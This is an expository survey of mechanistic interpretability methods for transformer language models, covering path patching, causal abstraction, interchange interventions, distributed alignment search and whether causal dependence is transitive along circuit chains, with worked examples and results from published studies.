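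In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and used it to predict the result of an upstream change on another task. In this task, the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. It was right 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours instead of focusing on the wrong ones. When the researchers forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 81.5%. The mover heads downstream attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts. Doing the same to a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to brought accuracy to 93.7%.

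### Stating the claim as a set of paths

We can know that heads 3.0 and 8.6 matter without knowing whether one acts through the other. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) therefore define a claim about where a behaviour is located as a set of paths from input to output. The claim is that these paths carry the behaviour on a stated distribution of inputs and that all other paths are unimportant.

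To test such a claim, they rewrite the network so that every path has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a residual stream has four paths:

output = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

Normally, all four copies of the input are identical. Suppose a researcher claims that f₁ does not use what f₀ computes. The only path through both layers starts at x₃, so the researcher replaces x₃ with a different input and keeps the other three copies unchanged. If the output changes, the claim is wrong. To test a claim that many paths are unimportant, the researcher gives all of them the different input at once.

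The claims are rarely exactly true, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score them:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change in output under the claim) / (average change if no path matters)

A claim that lists every path scores 100%. A claim can score below zero if keeping only its paths gives a worse result than keeping none. The changes are absolute values, so a prediction that is too high on one text cannot cancel one that is too low on another.

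They applied this to induction heads in a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Induction heads continue repeated text. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", they raise the probability of "athan". In the standard explanation, a previous-token head marks "athan" as having followed "N", and the induction head uses this mark to find "athan" and copy it. The researchers turned this explanation into claims about the induction heads' values, queries and keys. Their baseline here was the claim that no path through the two induction heads matters.

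| Input to the induction heads | Initial claim | After adding paths |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Queries | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Keys | about 53% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The initial claim assumed that the values and queries come straight from the token embeddings. The researchers noticed that several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, and so add a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream. Adding these paths to the claim improved the score a good deal. The previous-token head was a real upstream cause, but the standard explanation had left out much of what the induction heads read, which a list of important heads would not have revealed.

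### Freezing the other heads or leaving them free

In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) use what they call total-effect path patching, which lets all components other than the sender recompute instead of freezing them. They run the clean prompt with the sender's output corrupted and save the receiver's altered output. They then run the clean prompt again, replacing only the receiver's output with the saved one. They report, for example, a link from head 2 in layer 10, which reads the conditions of logical rules, to head 23 in layer 14, which helps match those conditions to known facts.

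Nguyen and colleagues state that such a link does not establish direct communication, since the change may have passed through other heads or MLPs before reaching the receiver. They also note that the score cannot exceed the receiver's own influence on the output, so pairs with strong receivers tend to rank higher. A sender that completely controls a weak receiver would score low. Wang and colleagues' version shares this second limitation because it also measures the receiver's effect on the answer.

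Whether the missing freeze matters depends on the claim. The freeze is necessary to show that M reads A's output directly. If the claim is only that A affects the answer through M, the unfrozen version is the better test, because it counts indirect routes from A to M that the freeze would remove. At the other extreme, *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes restoring all downstream components to their original values, which leaves only a component's direct effect on the output.

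| Method | What stays fixed while A changes | What a change in the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | M | A has an effect that goes around M |
| Path patching | Every other head | A reaches M without passing through another head |
| Unfrozen path patching | Nothing | A reaches M by some route |
| Direct-effect patching | Everything after A | A acts on the output without help from later components |

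### Testing what an early route carries

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) used a single route to test a claim about what the network computes upstream. They trained 10-layer transformers on an arithmetic task. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the model must output the digit at that position when N is written in base B. This digit is ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B, so the answer for N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1 is 15. Three networks, trained from different random seeds, were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training.

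Probe results suggested that the networks follow the formula step by step. At the token that holds D, a linear probe could recover the quotient N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96 at layer 2, where 1 is perfect. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the network computes the quotient there and sends it to the positions that produce the answer.

Darade and Thorat first ablated the route by preventing the answer positions from attending to the D token in chosen layers. Blocking this attention in layer 0 had no effect, but blocking it in layers 0 and 1 lowered accuracy to 73.08%, and blocking it in all layers lowered it to 32.06%. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 caused almost no loss. Blocking layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91.04%, but adding layer 1 lowered it to 35.06%. The answer positions therefore depend most on what they read in layer 1, which is the state of the D token after one layer of processing.

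This makes it less likely that the quotient is computed late, but doesn't rule out that it is computed early, because probes could already read it in the first layers. The ablation shows that the route matters, but not what information it carries. The researchers therefore patched the route by taking the keys and values at the D token from a second prompt, the donor, and giving them only to the answer positions. Everything else, including the D token's own residual stream, came from the original prompt, the source.

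Patching layer 1 alone, with a donor that differed only in D, produced the donor's answer 67.63% of the time and the source's answer 25.11% of the time, averaged across the three networks. Two networks gave the donor's answer in about 80% of cases, but the third gave it in only 42.72%, slightly less often than it gave the source's answer. Layer 1 evidently carries much, but not all, of the signal.

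The decisive experiment patched the route in every layer, with three kinds of donor.

| Donor differs from source in | Answer follows source | Answer follows donor |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

A donor changed the answer only when it had a different D. Donors with a different N or B also have a different quotient, so they would have changed the answer too if the answer positions were reading the quotient from this route. The route therefore carries the requested digit position and not the quotient, even though a probe can find the quotient there. The probe may succeed partly because these quantities could often be read fairly well even from untrained networks.

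The result applies to only one route. Darade and Thorat did not analyze the computation at the answer positions, where N, B and D arrive mostly by separate routes, so the networks might still compute a quotient there. But the experiment shows the circuit tracers' method working as intended. The researchers changed an upstream cause, confined the change to one route, and chose donors for which two explanations predicted different answers.

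### What the method assumes

Researchers can block only the mediators they have thought of. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) examines how one head, Head 3, affects a model's output. Path patching tests one connection at a time while other heads still receive Head 3's output, so it could miss heads that carry the effect together. The researchers therefore ablated Head 3 while freezing four candidate mediators at once. In the cases where dust dimmed the light most, freezing them removed only 3% of the effect. Freezing four control heads instead gave −4%, so freezing heads causes a change of about that size anyway. The experiment does not show whether the effect reaches the output through MLPs, through many heads with small contributions, or directly.

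Reading a result as the share of an effect that passes through M also assumes that M interacts little with other routes. Suppose that M and B both copy A, and that Y depends on M and B. When X = 1, setting A to 0 turns Y off in both networks below, but blocking and path patching lead to different conclusions about M.

| | Y = (M or B) | Y = (M and B) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A's effect that disappears when M is held at 1 | All | None |
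| Share of A's effect that appears when only M receives the change | None | All |

In the first network, either copy is enough to keep Y on, so restoring M repairs the output and corrupting M alone does not damage it. In the second network, Y needs both copies, so restoring M alone does not repair the output and corrupting M alone damages it. The two methods would agree if the effects of M and B on Y were additive. Running both is therefore a useful check for interactions between M and B, which papers that report only path patching omit.

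How closely the separate effects of components sum to their joint effect varies. For attention heads in GPT-2 models, Vig and colleagues found that the sum was within about 11% of the joint effect. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0 and the joint effect was 112.3. Some of that gap arises because they measured effects as a ratio of probabilities, and effects that add in logits multiply in that ratio. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026), which studies how a finished or unfinished neighbouring function affects the code that models write, used log-odds, which avoids this problem. In three models, patching 19 heads together had 1.41, 1.00 and 1.53 times the summed effect of patching them one at a time. Summing single-head effects can therefore estimate the joint effect accurately in one model and miss about a third of it in another.

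Finally, the method assumes that no other component compensates for the change. Path patching's freeze prevents this only before the receiver. In the last pass, later heads can still change, so when a corrupted S-inhibition signal reaches a name mover in layer 9, backup heads in layers 10 and 11 may partly restore the answer and make the S-inhibition head look less important than it is. Freezing those heads too would prevent this, but it would also block any real causal paths through them. Wang and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they measured how much the S-inhibition heads' position and name signals matter. Because later name movers and backup heads depend on earlier ones, they used ordinary activation patching and let the effects spread through the whole network.

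## The causal abstraction view: the whole explanation must predict the interventions

Path patching can show that an early head affects the answer through a later one, but not what either head computes. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and their colleagues developed the third view, which requires an explanation to include what the heads compute. The claim that the duplicate-token heads detect a repeated name, and so cause the answer "Mary", becomes part of a larger claim that GPT-2 small carries out a particular algorithm. To test this larger claim, researchers write out the algorithm, state which part of the network corresponds to each step, and check whether the algorithm predicts what the network does when they change those parts.

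Causal abstraction is the relation that must hold between a network and a simpler description of it for the description to be faithful. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the full theory in *Causal Abstraction*.

### A simple model and an alignment

Their main example is hierarchical equality, a task whose input is four shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither pair does, and False if only one pair matches. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

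- Y₁ is True if the first two shapes are the same.
- Y₂ is True if the last two shapes are the same.
- The answer, Z, is True if Y₁ and Y₂ are equal.

This algorithm is the simple model (the "high-level model" in the literature). It is a causal model, so researchers can intervene on its variables too.

Geiger and colleagues also wrote weights by hand for a small network that does the task. An even smaller network is enough to show the method. It represents each shape by one number (triangle 1, square 2, pentagon 3), and its first layer has four neurons:

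a₁ = max(0, X₁ − X₂) and a₂ = max(0, X₂ − X₁)

b₁ = max(0, X₃ − X₄) and b₂ = max(0, X₄ − X₃)

The sum p = a₁ + a₂ is the distance between the first two numbers, and q = b₁ + b₂ is the distance between the last two. Later neurons compute

score = |p − q| − 0.9 × (p + q)

and the network answers False if the score is above 0 and True otherwise. The score is above 0 only when exactly one pair matches.

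An alignment connects the two models by giving each variable of the simple model its own set of neurons, with no overlap between sets, and a rule for translating those neurons' values into the variable's value. Here, Y₁ gets a₁ and a₂, where (0, 0) means True and anything else means False. Y₂ gets b₁ and b₂ with the same rule. The neurons that compute the score belong to no variable, so the simple model leaves them out. The alignment is a substantial part of the claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that two models can agree under matching interventions without this agreement showing where in the network each variable sits.

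### One interchange intervention by hand

An interchange intervention is activation patching applied to the neurons for one variable. The researcher patches their values from a source input into a run on a base input, makes the same swap in the simple model, and compares the two models' answers.

Suppose the base is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the source is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), and the variable is Y₂.

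| Run | Y₁, Y₂ | Simple model's answer | a₁, a₂ | b₁, b₂ | Score | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | True, False | False | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.1 | False |
| Source | False, True | False | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.1 | False |
| Base with Y₂ from the source | True, True | True | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | True |

The two models agree after the swap. This agreement is informative because both unpatched inputs have the answer False, so a patch that only copied the source's answer into the base run would not have changed the answer.

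### Exact abstraction

Write L for the network, H for the simple model and i for an intervention on the network. The alignment supplies two translations: τ turns a state of the network into a state of the simple model, and ω turns an intervention on the network into one on the simple model. H is an exact abstraction of L if, for every intervention the alignment covers,

τ(L under i) = H under ω(i)

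As *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) describes this condition, intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the simple model. In mathematical terms, the two operations commute.

With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs, 6,561 base-source pairs for swapping one variable, and 531,441 combinations for swapping both variables from different sources. Geiger and colleagues' handmade network passes all of these tests.

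Interchange interventions use only values that the network produces on some input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) therefore treats agreement under them as a weaker relation than agreement under arbitrary settings. With this restriction, researchers don't have to write the translation rules for intermediate variables themselves. If Y₂ is True on some input, the values its neurons take on that input count as True. The method fails if two inputs produce identical values in those neurons but the algorithm gives Y₂ different values, because the neurons then cannot stand for Y₂.

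### Approximate abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer the simple model predicts. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy.

IIA is one measure of approximate abstraction. Such a measure generally requires a way of comparing two states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way of summarising the comparisons, such as an average or a worst case. Each choice affects what the score means. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the example of swapping each variable with probability 0.1 or 0.5. The test at 0.5 is much more severe, so the two scores support different claims about the same network.

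An average can also hide which inputs an explanation works for. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis that the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct looks up an answer by its group's position in a list. Each prompt listed ten groups, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then asked who filled a cup. The hypothesis held well for the first three groups and the last one, where IIA was 90%, but poorly for the six in between.

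Rare errors take many random tests to find. If an explanation is wrong on 1% of interventions, it takes about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mismatch. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) found in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that the number of tests needed depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network.

### Learning which subspace to patch

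In the example above, every variable had its own neurons. Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also helps to represent other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°:

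h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

The network answers True if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping in the source's first input should make the answer True. But if a researcher aligns the first input with h₁ and patches that neuron, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer stays False. If the researcher instead rotates both neurons' activations back by 20°, swaps the first coordinate and rotates forward again, the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88 and the answer is True. The first patch failed because the alignment was wrong, even though the algorithm was right.

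Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network, and the number of dimensions to patch.
2. For many pairs of base and source, the researcher works out the algorithm's answer after the swap.
3. The network processes each base with only the chosen dimensions of the rotated activation taken from the source.
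4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the patched subspace, the new activation is

base + R Rᵀ (source − base)

The base activation therefore stays the same outside the subspace. Later versions also learn the number of dimensions or search over token positions, but *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that all these methods require the investigator to specify an algorithm in advance.

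In their 2023 experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained networks on hierarchical equality. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found an alignment for Y₁ and Y₂ with an IIA of 1.00, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached only 0.60. A rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and computes everything else at the end scored 0.52, where chance is 0.50. Comparing rival algorithms is necessary because several of them give the right answer on every input.

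The search can itself create some agreement. On untrained networks that performed at chance, DAS could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. Later sections cover two related problems: learned subspaces that produce an effect the network does not normally produce, and the theorem that unrestricted alignments can fit any algorithm.

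An explanation can also have a perfect score and still put a step of the computation in the wrong place. Geiger and colleagues studied the language model BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace in layer 9 had an IIA of 1.00 for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second. But within that subspace they found a smaller one that represented the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Layer 9 apparently holds the two words, and the model compares them later. The first result alone would have suggested that the comparison happens upstream of that point. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of 0.51, so that network does seem to compute the relation itself.

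### What a claim about an upstream cause requires

Suppose a researcher claims that A causes Y through M. Written as an algorithm with 0/1 values, the claim is A = X, M = A and Y = M. A network that implements this algorithm has to meet several requirements.

- A and M need separate alignments. If the same neurons stood for both, every patch would set both.
- After a swap of A alone, or of M alone, the answer must match the source.
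- After a swap of both from different sources, the answer must match M's source, whatever value A has.
- After a swap of A alone, M must take the value that the algorithm predicts.

The three toy networks from the discussion of the strict view show why tests on M are not enough. In network 1, M copies A. In network 2, M copies X and nothing reads A. In network 3, M is 1 if either A or B is 1, and both copy X. In network 4, which is new, A and M both copy X, and Y is 1 if an odd number of X, A and M are 1. Without interventions, Y equals X in all four. The table shows how often the algorithm's predictions are right when all combinations of base and source are equally likely.

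| Test | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after a swap of M | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answer after a swap of A | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Answer after a swap of both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Value of M after a swap of A | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

A researcher who tests only M gets a perfect score in every network, although the algorithm is wrong about three of them. Testing A as well shows that it is wrong about networks 2 and 3. Network 4 passes both single tests even though M does not depend on A, and only the joint swap or inspecting M's value reveals this. The circuit tracers' blocking experiment is the special case of the joint swap in which M's source is the base.

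The same requirements apply to the IOI circuit. Here A is the earlier position of the repeated name, aligned with the duplicate-token and induction heads, and M is the signal in the S-inhibition heads. The source sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Swapping its value of A into the original sentence should make GPT-2 small answer "John". Swapping A while holding M at its original value should leave the answer as "Mary". The S-inhibition heads should also respond to the swap of A as they do to the source sentence.

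Checking M's value is sometimes redundant. If the answer always follows M when both variables are set, then it also follows whatever value M takes when only A is swapped. A correct answer then implies a correct M, provided that different values of M lead to different answers. If two values lead to the same answer, we cannot tell from the output which one M has. IIA compares only outputs, so, as Méloux and colleagues note, even a perfect score does not verify the intermediate variables.

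The parts that an explanation leaves out need testing too. If B in network 3 were 0 on every input tested, the algorithm would pass all the tests above, even though B can override A. Méloux and colleagues built six pairs of valid and invalid explanations to compare measures of abstraction. IIA separated only two. Their own measure, which changes several variables at once and also perturbs the left-out parts, separated all six, but it missed two when the left-out parts were not perturbed.

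### Trained networks with more than one possible algorithm

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a logic task whose answer is (P and Q) or R, where P, Q and R are facts about whether certain input tokens match. The formula (P or R) and (Q or R) gives the same answer on every input, so an alignment that covers only the final answer, near the output, fits both formulas.

Interventions on the intermediate variables distinguish "(P and Q) or R" from the equivalent formula "(P or R) and (Q or R)". For example, P, Q and R could all be false in the base input, while P and Q are true and R is false in the source input. If the network computes "P and Q", copying that variable's value from the source into the base makes the answer True. If it computes "P or R", copying its value leaves the answer False, because "Q or R" is still false in the base. Li and colleagues found a location in layer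 7 that represents "P and Q" almost perfectly, which supports the first formula.

An earlier token position also seemed to represent the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. Interventions there worked when "P and Q" was false, in which case the answer is simply R. If the position held only R, and P, Q and R were independent and each true half the time, the expected score would be 13/16, or about 0.81. The intermediate score thus came from mistaking R, an upstream variable, for the final answer.

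In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied the case where two values of M lead to the same answer. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and used DAS to find separate subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, the first two variables each had an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the starting month's IIA fell by about 80 points, while the answer's reached 100%. The MLP evidently combines the two upstream variables.

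To find the month six months after August, a model could count around a cycle of 12 and get 2, for February, or it could compute 8 + 6 = 14 and have later layers convert 14 to February. Both algorithms predict the same month after every swap of the starting month or the number to add, so we cannot distinguish them by checking only the output month.

Feucht and colleagues therefore moved the downstream value into ordinary addition prompts, where 2 and 14 are different answers. In more than 60% of cases Llama gave the full sum or, oddly, the sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. Even for month questions Llama had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the patch produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions. This is good evidence for ordinary addition. But the sums came from unpatched month questions, so the experiment identifies what M holds but doesn't show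 that the starting-month subspace sets it. A stricter test would first swap the starting month and then move the resulting sum into an addition prompt.

### Mediation, path patching and ablation as special cases

That stricter test would be a recursive interchange intervention, in which the patched value comes from a run that already contains a patch. Geiger and colleagues describe path patching this way in a 2025 paper that recasts most interpretability methods as tests of some simple causal model. Patching the sender gives the receiver a new value, which a second patch inserts into a fresh run. That value is M's response to a change in A, which a claim about an upstream cause has to predict. Path patching alone only measures how this value affects the output, because it involves no algorithm that specifies what the value should be.

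Under causal abstraction, causal mediation analysis tests a model with three variables: the input X, a hidden part of the network Z, and the output Y. If Z carries the input's whole effect, the indirect effect through Z equals the total effect, and the model is a chain, X → Z → Y, with no direct arrow from X to Y. Z's values are still raw activations, so a successful test shows that the whole effect passes through Z, but not what Z represents. A claim about an internal component A that acts through a downstream component M requires a longer chain, X → A → M → Y, and separate interventions on A and M.

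Ablation has a different structure, the three-variable collider X → Y ← Z, in which two arrows point into Y. Z is 0 if the component is intact and 1 if the researcher has ablated it. Y is the network's usual output when Z is 0 and the degraded output when Z is 1. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation can test whether a network uses a concept but does not characterise how it does so.

If the ablated component is a name mover, the collider's only variables are the sentence, the switch and the answer. It has no variable for the duplicate-token heads, so it makes no prediction about them that the ablation could test.

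## Whether dependence passes along a chain

On the strict view, showing that an upstream component A changes a mediator M, and that M changes the output Y, does not establish that A changes Y, and there are simple counterexamples. Suppose a researcher ablates the name movers and the output changes, then patches the duplicate-token heads and the name movers' attention shifts. To claim that the duplicate-token heads change the output, the researcher would, on this view, still need to patch them and measure the output. Readers of circuit diagrams can easily miss this because they naturally follow the arrows from one end to the other.

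### Two links that hold and a chain that does not

Hitchcock (2001) retells the best-known counterexample, from the philosopher Ned Hall, in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it coming, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked if the boulder had not fallen, and would have died without ducking. Yet the boulder's fall did not save the hiker's life, because the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had not fallen.

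Beckers and Vennekens (2017), in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, write the story as two equations:

Duck = Boulder

Dies = Boulder and not Duck

The boulder appears in both. It makes the hiker duck, and it is also the only reason that ducking matters.

A network can have a similar structure. Let M = A and Y = M + (1 − A), with A = 1 in the clean run.

| Experiment | A | M | Y |
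|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A set to 0, M held at 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Setting M to 0 changes the output, and setting A to 0 changes M, but setting A to 0 leaves the output at 1. A reaches Y by two routes, and they cancel. Calculus gives the same answer, because the chain rule adds up the routes:

dY/dA = (effect of A on M × effect of M on Y) + direct effect of A on Y = (1 × 1) + (−1) = 0

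Someone who tests the two links separately learns only the product in the first bracket.

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in a trained network, but Mueller points out that the problem can arise without it. A may strongly affect M, and M may strongly affect the output, while A has very little effect on the output. For example, suppose Y = M + k(1 − A), where k is the strength of the direct route. Setting M to 0 lowers Y by 1 for any value of k.

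| k | Change in Y when A is set to 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 |

When k is 0.9, a researcher who keeps only components with large effects would leave A out of the circuit. When k is 2, a researcher would infer from the chain that A raises Y, but A lowers it.

Opposing routes seem to occur in GPT-2 small, for example in head 3.0's effects through the keys and the values of the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues did not find that these effects cancel, but they could not have inferred the size or direction of the total effect just from knowing that head 3.0 affects the S-inhibition heads and that those heads affect the answer.

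### A chain can also break with only one route

In another example from philosophy, a dog bites a right-handed bomber on the right hand, so the bomber presses the detonator button with the left hand instead. The bite changes how the bomber presses the button, and the bomb would not go off if nobody pressed the button. But the bite makes no difference to the explosion, even though it could affect the bomb only through the button.

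David Lewis, in *Causation As Influence* (2000), attributes this kind of failure to a mismatch between two patterns of dependence. The bite can change which hand presses the button, but whether the bomb explodes depends only on whether the button is pressed.

Zero ablation can create the same mismatch. Take the invented head from the first section, which outputs 6 on sentences that repeat a name and 4 on sentences that do not. Suppose an upstream component A determines whether the head outputs 6 or 4, and the model's output is on whenever the head's value is above 3. Setting the head to 0 turns the model's output off. Ablating A moves the head from 6 to 4, and the model's output stays on. The zero ablation set the head to a value that A cannot produce, so its result does not show whether the model's output depends on A.

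### Halpern's conditions

Halpern (2016), in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, gives conditions that are sufficient for inferring that A causes C when A causes B and B causes C. Mueller reports two sets of conditions and doubts that neural networks often meet either.

The first set requires two values for each variable, such that:

1. A = a₁ gives M = m₁.
2. M = m₁ gives Y = y₁.
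3. A = a₂ gives M = m₂.
4. A = a₂ and M = m₂ together give Y = y₂.
5. y₁ and y₂ are different.

Billiards meets these conditions. If the player shoots, the first ball moves and knocks the second into a pocket. If the player does not shoot, the first ball stays still, and with no shot and no moving first ball, the second stays still too. The cancelling network does not meet them, because A = 0 and M = 0 together give Y = 1, the same value as in the clean run.

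Mueller objects that many components feed M at once, so probably no value of A by itself determines M's value. Name mover 9.6, for example, reads a residual stream to which 108 earlier heads and 9 MLPs may have added something at the same token, so no setting of a single earlier head guarantees a particular query.

This objection is right if the conditions must hold whatever the rest of the network does. Halpern's own version is weaker because it holds the background circumstances fixed, which for a network means fixing the prompt. M and Y then each take a definite value when A changes, so the first four conditions are easy to meet. The only hard one is the fifth, which now amounts to the claim that changing A changes Y. Halpern proves that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so checking them on a given prompt means changing A and looking at the output, which is the experiment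 that the chain was supposed to replace.

The second set is more useful, because a researcher might be able to check it from the wiring. It has two conditions:

- Reachability: for every value M can take, some value of A produces it.
- Bottleneck: M lies on every causal path from A to Y.

If both conditions hold, and A changes M and M changes Y, then A changes Y. To see why, suppose that setting M to m₂ changes Y. By reachability, some value a₂ of A produces m₂. Since A can affect Y only through M, setting A to a₂ changes Y in the same way.

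The boulder and the cancelling network violate the bottleneck condition, because A also reaches the output directly. The dog bite violates reachability, because the bomber presses the button whether or not the dog bites. If M can only be 0 or 1, any A that changes M can produce both values, so the bottleneck condition is enough. This is why the inference works in network 1, where M copies A and Y copies M.

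A single head or neuron in a transformer will usually fail both conditions. On the bottleneck condition, Mueller notes that if M is one of n neurons in the layer between A and a later neuron, there are n possible paths, and the number grows exponentially with the distance between layers. The residual stream adds paths that skip layers. The reachability condition usually fails because M's value depends on many other components and A controls only part of it.

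A may still be relevant if these two conditions fail. Halpern stresses that they are not necessary, since effects along several paths may not cancel. A researcher who finds that M is not a bottleneck therefore cannot determine from the chain alone whether A is relevant.

### The whole residual stream as a bottleneck

The whole residual stream between two layers, across all token positions, is a bottleneck because later components read only from it. If a researcher fixes the stream only at the last token, later attention heads can still read the signal from another position.

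Mueller suggests that chains through the entire residual vector would be transitive, but a bottleneck does not guarantee transitivity without reachability. Suppose that the cancelling network carries A and M in a stream S = (A, M), and that the output Y depends only on S. The clean value of S is (1, 1), and setting A to 0 changes it to (0, 0). Setting S to (1, 0), a value that A cannot produce, changes Y to 0. So A changes S and S changes Y, but A does not change Y, even though S is a bottleneck.

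The same is true of a real attention head. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions at each token, and a head can write to only 64 of them. Replacing the whole stream with its value from another prompt changes it in a way that no single head could. The inference is safe if the replacement is the stream that results from changing A, but obtaining that stream already requires running the experiment on A.

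A patch of the whole stream therefore cannot show which earlier component was the cause. In the IOI task, suppose a researcher runs the corrupted prompt and restores the clean stream at every position after layer 5. Every later computation is identical to the clean run, so the model answers "Mary" and the score is exactly 1. The result would be the same after any other layer, for any pair of prompts of equal length, and whether head 3.0 found the repeated name or did nothing. Patching the stream at one token is informative because the stream at one token is not a bottleneck. When Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the last token of a landmark's name, they could not have known beforehand how far this would restore the answer.

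Narrower bottlenecks exist, but they have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Head 3.0 writes at the second "John", and its signal can reach later tokens only through the keys and values they read there. Together, all those keys and values form a bottleneck for head 3.0, and equally for every other layer 3 head at that token. Mueller sees no reason to expect bottlenecks at the level of heads, neurons or features, the units people have some hope of understanding.

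### The succession feature in Pythia-70M

Circuit searches often require every component to affect the output, which can remove the early part of a chain. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found the circuit that Mueller re-examined and described it in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They broke the activations of Pythia-70M into features, grouped a large body of text into clusters of similar predictions, and searched for a circuit for each cluster. They kept a feature only if its estimated effect on the probability of the correct next token passed a threshold, and filtered the connections in a similar way.

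In one cluster, the model continues sequences such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3". Marks and colleagues found two mechanisms. Some features promote the next item in a series, while others detect a pattern like "A3 … A" and copy the 3.

One succession feature in layer 3 had no incoming edges until Mueller made the feature's own activation the target of the search. That search found the number and list detectors described earlier. The new circuit also had a parallel chain for punctuation, in which layer 0 features respond to all commas, layer 1 features respond only to commas in lists of numbers, and layer 2 features respond to commas and items in such lists.

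This is good evidence that a search aimed at the output can miss causes of an important intermediate feature, but weaker evidence that dependence fails to pass along this chain. The number detectors may affect the output through the succession feature while other routes cancel that effect, or their effect may be too small to pass the threshold. The two searches also measured different quantities, a log-probability and an activation, so their thresholds aren't comparable. Blocking could separate these explanations. If other routes cancel the effect, ablating the number detectors while holding the succession feature at its clean value should move the output more than ablating them alone.

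Including every local cause would instead let in incidental ones. Mueller's search also found features that respond inside citations written in a particular format, and these probably reflect the texts in the cluster rather than how the model counts. Mueller recommends keeping some local causes, using more varied texts to exclude incidental ones, and reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two nodes it connects. Researchers who only want to know which components to edit or prune can reasonably still require that each one affect the output.

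### Causes that make no net difference

Some philosophers would accept all of these examples and still call A a cause. Lewis defines a cause of an event as anything connected to it by a chain of dependence. Causation is then transitive even where dependence is not, and A is a cause of Y in the cancelling network. In Lewis's example, Black makes a threatening move, Red counters it, and the countermove wins Red the game. Lewis holds that Black's move caused Red's victory, although Red would have won without it. Historians reason this way when they trace a chain of events and conclude that the first caused the last.

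Beckers and Vennekens report that, unlike Lewis, almost all philosophers reject transitivity as a general rule. Hitchcock argues that we don't need it, because in ordinary cases the last event in a chain depends on the first anyway.

Lewis's definition also would not help anyone find a circuit, which is supposed to be a small part of the network. Broadbent (2010), in *Causes of causes*, notes that transitivity suits an unselective notion of causation. In a transformer, most early components affect the answer through a chain of changes, so most of the network would count as a cause.

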